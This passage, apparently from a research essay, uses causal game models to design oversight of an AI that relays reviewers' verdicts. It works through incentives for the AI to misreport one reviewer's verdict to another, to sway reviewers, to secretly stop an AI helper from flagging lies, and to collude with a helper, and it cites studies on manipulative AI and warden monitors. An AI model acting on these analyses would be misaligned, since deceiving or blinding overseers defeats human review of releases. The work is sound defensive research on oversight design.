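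Gibbard's theorem does not rule out honest voting on a release decision, because the decision has only two outcomes. The strategic voting above came from private information, not from conflicting preferences. The theorem matters more when reviewers' feedback trains a system that could behave in many different ways.

A follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that for a common family of learning methods, a human can quickly calculate the most advantageous demonstration. These methods in effect average the demonstrations, so the human exaggerates to pull the average back toward their own preference. Suppose a system is trained on the average of two ratings from 0 to 10. If reviewer 1 has given its work a 2 and reviewer 2 thinks it deserves a 6, reviewer 2 should give it a 10 to bring the average to 6.

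This gives the AI a new reason to misreport one reviewer to another. Suppose reviewer 1 gave a 6, but the AI tells reviewer 2 that she gave a 2. He responds with a 10, and the average is 8. In the relay game, the AI benefited from making reviewer 1 sound more favourable than she was, whereas here it benefits from making her sound harsher. The path through his belief about her judgment is the same in both cases, so the graph alone can't show which misreport benefits the AI.

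Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to collect demonstrations from real work whose results matter to the people doing it, which makes lying costly. In a vote between three options by three people, giving each person a direct reward for the option they vote for reduces the share of cases open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. They also prove that nobody gains by lying if the demonstration matters enough compared with what the robot does later. (They state the required weight in terms of the largest reward for a single step, but for a task with many steps the argument seems to need the largest total reward.)

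Kleine Buening and colleagues look for training methods that give labellers no reason to misreport. They prove that, in the worst case, any such method performs $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, the method could achieve as little as a tenth of the possible welfare. Here the developers commit first, by choosing a training method before the labellers respond.

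The paper's own method is approximately strategyproof, so a labeller can gain little by lying. It estimates what each labeller wants and takes a median of the estimates, allowing for uncertainty. If the training data covers the relevant behaviour well enough, the result approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and samples grow, so the worst case need not be typical.

A median is harder to shift than an average. If three reviewers would honestly give ratings of 2, 6 and 7, the third can raise the average from 5 to 6 by giving a 10, but the median stays at 6. Under a median, he has no reason to adjust his rating to offset his colleagues', so the AI can't exploit such adjustments by misreporting their ratings. It could still mislead a reviewer who treats a colleague's rating as evidence about the work.

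## Oversight designs that remove or move the incentive

A company can decide who learns what from whom, even if it cannot change what an AI gains from a release. Each such decision changes the causal game's graph, so a modeller can check which incentives it removes and which it adds. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* classifies the changes a designer can make. The numbers about reviewers and the application of this classification to the relay example are new.

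### Four basic changes

Any change to a causal game is a combination of four basic ones.

| Change | Example in the relay game |
|---|---|
| Replace a variable's probabilities, or the arrows into it | Reviewer 1 tells reviewer 2 her verdict herself (J₁ → J₂) |
| Replace a decision rule, or the function of a chance or utility node | Developers make the AI report truthfully |
| Add a variable | An AI helper comments on the AI's reports |
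| Remove a variable | The AI no longer sends reviewer 2 a message |

These are enough because a designer can turn any game into any other by adding all the new game's variables, removing all the old game's variables, and then setting how each player chooses a decision rule.

In one of the paper's examples, the designer of the hiring game hides the worker's degree from the firm by deleting the information link from the degree to the hiring decision. As a side effect, the worker's decision rule no longer matters to the firm, because the degree was its only clue to how hard he works.

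With the payoffs given earlier, the firm would then hire everyone, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the worker would skip the degree and get 5. The firm also gets 0.5 in each equilibrium where it sees degrees, so hiding them does not lower its payoff. The worker no longer has a reason to get a degree as a signal.

A change is incentive invariant if no decision rule gains or loses a dependence on another rule or function. Hiding the degree is not incentive invariant. Neither is adding a direct channel between the reviewers, because it makes the AI's decision rule irrelevant to reviewer 2. In oversight, the change is meant to break that dependence. The paper measures how robust a dependence is by the smallest number of variables a designer must intervene on to break it. Here the number is one, because stopping the AI from learning reviewer 1's verdict is enough.

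The effect of a change also depends on who knows about it, and an added reward can make the outcome worse if only one player knows. In another of the paper's examples, two prisoners serve two years each if both betray the other, and one year each if both stay silent. The designer decides to free them both if they stay silent, but tells only Alice. She now considers both silence and betrayal reasonable. If she picks one at random while Bob betrays her as before, they serve an average of 4.5 years in total, up from 4.

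Secrecy can also be useful. Suppose a company shows reviewer 2 the original verdicts from reviewer 1 before anyone retrains the AI to account for the change. An AI that always reports approval will then contradict those verdicts about half the time, and reviewer 2 will notice.

In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a variable that feeds guidance into one team member's decision, to steer the whole team towards an equilibrium that achieves both its main goal and a second goal. Their agents share a reward. In the basic relay game, interests differ and every equilibrium has the same outcome, so there is no better equilibrium to steer towards.

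### Four designs for the relay example

A company could trust the AI to report reviewer 1's verdict, let her tell reviewer 2 directly, or let him decide on the release without her. It could also collect sealed votes, each based on the reviewer's own signal, and release the software only if both approve.

| Design | AI's gain from misreporting reviewer 1 | AI's gain from swaying reviewer 1 | Reviewers' payoff without manipulation |
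|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI relay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Direct channel between reviewers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer 2 decides alone | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sealed sincere votes, both required | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The gains are increases in the probability of release, assuming the reviewers keep their usual decision rules. Swaying reviewer 1 means getting her to approve everything, for example through a summary the AI writes for her.

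With a trusted relay, reviewer 2 follows the reported verdict. If the AI reports approval every time, or if reviewer 1 approves everything, the AI gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Truthful reports give the payoff of 0.3 calculated earlier.

With a direct channel, the reviewer gives her verdict to the person who decides on release, so the AI gains nothing by misreporting it. He still follows her verdict, though, so the AI can raise the release rate from 0.5 to 1 by swaying her.

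If he decides alone, neither her verdict nor a report of it affects the release. He follows his own signal and gets the same 0.2 as in the worked example.

With sealed votes, the release rate is 0.31 and the payoff 0.25, as calculated earlier for sincere voting. If the AI sways reviewer 1, reviewer 2's vote decides every case, so the release rate rises to 0.5, a gain of 0.19.

A direct channel therefore removes the AI's gain from misreporting reviewer 1, but influencing her remains just as valuable. The channel may even make her a more likely target. With a trusted relay, an AI that lies about her has nothing more to gain by influencing her, because reviewer 2 already releases everything. With a direct channel, it has to influence her to get the same result.

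Isolating reviewer 2 removes both gains but discards reviewer 1's information, which is worth 0.1. This is a loss only if reviewer 2 could have trusted the reports. In the equilibrium of the basic relay game, he gets 0.2 whether or not he is isolated, so isolating him would lose nothing.

To choose between the designs, the company needs to estimate the probability that the AI has swayed reviewer 1 without anyone noticing. The 20% threshold for voting sincerely also applies to this choice, so a direct channel is best below 20% and sealed votes are best above it. Isolation does as well as sealed votes only if that probability is 100%.

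The figures for sealed votes depend on sincere voting. If reviewer 2 always approves, as he does in the strategic equilibrium, sealed votes have the same gains and payoff as a direct channel. Forcing him to vote sincerely would mean replacing his decision rule, which *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* describes as somewhat against the spirit of designing incentives, because it overrides a player's own choice. In practice, a company can't program a reviewer, but it could change his utility by scoring him on the accuracy of his own verdicts. He would then do best to follow his own signal.

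None of these designs protects reviewer 2 himself, because getting him to approve everything would still raise the release rate, by 0.5 in the first three designs and by 0.19 with sealed votes.

The direct channel also leaves D → M → J₂ → U in the graph. Reviewer 2 has no reason to use the AI's message once he knows the verdict, but he might still read it and be influenced. Removing the message as well would be safer.

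The company could protect reviewer 1 too by having her inspect the software without any material from the AI. Combined with a direct channel, this would reduce both gains in the table to zero. But she might judge less accurately without the AI's summary. If her accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, the payoff would fall from 0.3 to 0.25, and at 70% she would add nothing to reviewer 2's own judgment.

### Training a system to ignore some effects

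Developers can also leave the reviewers' channels alone and change what they train the AI to maximise. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this for delicate variables, such as a person's political beliefs, where a reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily do harm. Developers train the system as though its actions could not affect those beliefs, so they don't have to decide which beliefs to reward.

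They first choose a default action $\bar a$ and estimate $Z_{\bar a}$, the value that the delicate variable $Z$ would have if the system took that action. They then score any other action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

the utility that $a$ would produce if $Z$ alone had responded to the default. This is the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive. The model used for training contains no directed path from the decision to $Z$, so the system has no such incentive on $Z$.

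In a toy example, a system tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The system could push him into a river, and an ordinary system does. With a path-specific objective, developers score every plan as if he were still blocking the short route, so pushing him gains nothing and the system takes the long route. If he falls in for some other reason, the system takes the short route.

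A system trained this way can still affect $Z$ by accident. In a simulated recommender, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that $Z$ must also be stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad.

Ward and colleagues point out that penalising a system for changing people's preferences gives it a reason to keep those preferences as they are, perhaps by preventing people from developing new interests. In the relay example, an AI that lost reward whenever reviewer 2's opinion of reviewer 1 changed might hide evidence that reviewer 1 had become careless.

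### When the variable is a belief about a colleague

Reviewer 2's belief about reviewer 1's verdict (B in the single-agent diagram) is easy to manipulate, but it isn't hard to specify a reward for it. The belief should match the verdict, so a company that records verdicts can reward accurate reports. Reviewer 2's opinion of reviewer 1's competence is a better candidate for a path-specific objective, because nobody has a record of the correct opinion.

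Reviewer 2's opinion of reviewer 1 would need its own node. If the diagram merged both reviewers into one node and developers trained the AI to ignore that node, the AI would ignore everything it achieves through either reviewer. Developers would also need a causal model of how the AI's comments change the opinion, and a way to measure the opinion. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that beliefs can be hard to observe. The company could ask reviewer 2 how reliable he thinks reviewer 1 is, though he may not know how much his opinion affects his decisions.

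Developers must also choose the default. They could use the opinion he held before the AI's report, the one he would probably form from her past record, or the one he would form after hearing from an AI they trust. The estimate must not depend on what the AI being trained does, or the incentive returns. Experiments could measure the effects involved for a single report, but a series of reports also requires further assumptions, such as those developers can build into a simulation.

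Ignoring a belief can also remove too much of the incentive. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In a war game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak one. A weak defender prefers to retreat but stands its ground to look strong. When training ignored the defender's influence on the attacker, only the defender's direct preference between the two actions mattered, and it learned to be honest. In a betting game, the agent could earn a reward only by influencing another player's bet, so it learned nothing when training ignored that influence.

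The relay game has the same structure as the betting game because the AI's reward depends only on reviewer 2's decision. If developers made the AI ignore B, every report would earn the same reward, so it would have no incentive to lie or to tell the truth. Suppose it reported approvals and rejections at random with equal probability. A reviewer 2 who trusted the reports would release a random half of the software and get a payoff of 0. If he knew the reports were random, he would use his own signal and get 0.2. Accidental influence on B can therefore do as much damage as deliberate influence, and developers would need to reward accuracy separately.

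Sahbane and colleagues also tested shielding, which starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a better one only if it doesn't deceive the other player in any situation. This produced the best honest policy in both games. In the relay example, the starting policy could be truthful reporting. But checking for deception requires a model of reviewer 2's beliefs, and in the experiments the other player never adapted.

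A path-specific objective covers only the variables that developers list. Suppose developers train the AI to ignore reviewer 2's opinion of reviewer 1. If the AI also describes test results to reviewer 2, it can still gain by misdescribing them.

*MONA*, by Farquhar and colleagues, describes a method that could help if the AI first writes a summary for reviewer 1. Developers would score the summary immediately, so the AI would have no incentive to sway her to affect a release decision weeks later. But if her approval counts towards that score, the AI would still have an incentive to influence her. The final report to reviewer 2 also needs its own safeguard.

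### AI helpers as new targets

A company could give reviewer 2 an AI helper that warns him about misleading reports. In the graph, the helper's warning is a new node, H:

D → M → J₂ → U

D → M → H → J₂ → U

Adding a helper node does not delete any path, so reviewer 2 remains a possible target. The helper also becomes a possible target, as Ward and colleagues found for a single human with a helper. Adding the helper can still reduce the benefit of lying.

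Suppose the helper flags 90% of false reports of approval and 10% of true ones, and reviewer 2 releases software exactly when the AI reports an approval and the helper doesn't flag it. A truthful AI then gets 45% of software released, and an AI that always reports approval gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% released. The gain from lying falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

Reviewer 2 gains by following the helper even if he knows that the AI always reports approval. Without a flag, the probability that the software is good is 0.74, high enough for him to release it even when his own signal is bad. With a flag, the probability is 0.26, low enough for him to refuse even when his own signal is good. His payoff is 0.27 − 0.03 = 0.24, compared with 0.2 without the helper.

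But if the AI could secretly stop the helper from flagging anything, the release rate would rise from 0.5 to 1. This gain of 0.5 equals the gain from lying to a trusting reviewer with no helper. The design has moved most of the incentive from reviewer 2's belief to the helper.

If the helper works by checking reports against reviewer 1's recorded verdicts, the company could show him the record instead and raise his payoff to 0.3. Helpers are more useful against influence that no record can expose, such as slanted remarks about her competence.

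Ward and colleagues also consider giving the human advice based on the AI's internal computations. By the path criterion, the AI may then have an incentive to disguise those computations. Their concern that the helper and the AI might collude depends on how the helper makes decisions. A helper that follows functional decision theory would choose a whole policy, considering how that policy affects what the AI learns. It might therefore treat the AI leniently so that the AI learns to cooperate with it, even if both care only about the current step.

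### How well helpers work

People overseeing AI often need help. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed silent defects. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for helpers. In a preregistered study, 120 people made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, after talking to an AI. In two of the four, the AI tried to steer them towards a hidden goal. Half the design added a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could privately advise the person but not block anything. The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, although the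 warden was a weaker model. The reduction was smallest in the hiring task, at 19 percentage points, where it was not statistically significant.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden. If mistakes caused by manipulation and by false alarms are equally harmful, these averages imply that a warden is worthwhile only if more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative, since 8.6/(35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 0.20. If only 1% are, a successful manipulation would have to be about 24 times as harmful as a mistake caused by a false alarm for the warden to be worthwhile.

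In simulations with AI models in place of people, the manipulative AI succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. The weak warden's result is encouraging for people who need to supervise systems more capable than their wardens. But Wachowiak and colleagues prompted the manipulative AI to pursue its goal and did not train it against the warden. The experiments therefore show how well a warden works before the AI adapts to it, and don't test the new incentive to fool the warden.

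Supervisors may also fail to keep up with stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues, all four ways tested for a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one worked less well as the stronger system improved. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability. The same paper notes that AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invent problems.

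*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate with one AI adviser, which was assigned the wrong answer half the time, than with two AIs arguing opposite sides. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. For reviewer 2, these results suggest using two helpers with opposing goals, although each helper would be another player to model.

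*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, though not necessarily worse than people alone. This suggests that a company should compare a reviewer who has a helper with both the helper alone and the unaided reviewer.

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using debate or similar protocols to supervise more capable systems in production.

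With several overseers, the company also has to decide whether they share a helper. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small feasibility study in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-generated critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One small comparison can't show that the critique caused the agreement, but a shared helper could plausibly make overseers' ratings more alike.

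In the graph, a shared helper has arrows to both J₁ and J₂, so an AI that misleads the helper can sway both reviewers at once. With sealed votes, swaying one reviewer raises the release rate by 0.19, but swaying both raises it by 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Separate helpers would make it harder to sway both reviewers, unless the same false message fools both helpers.
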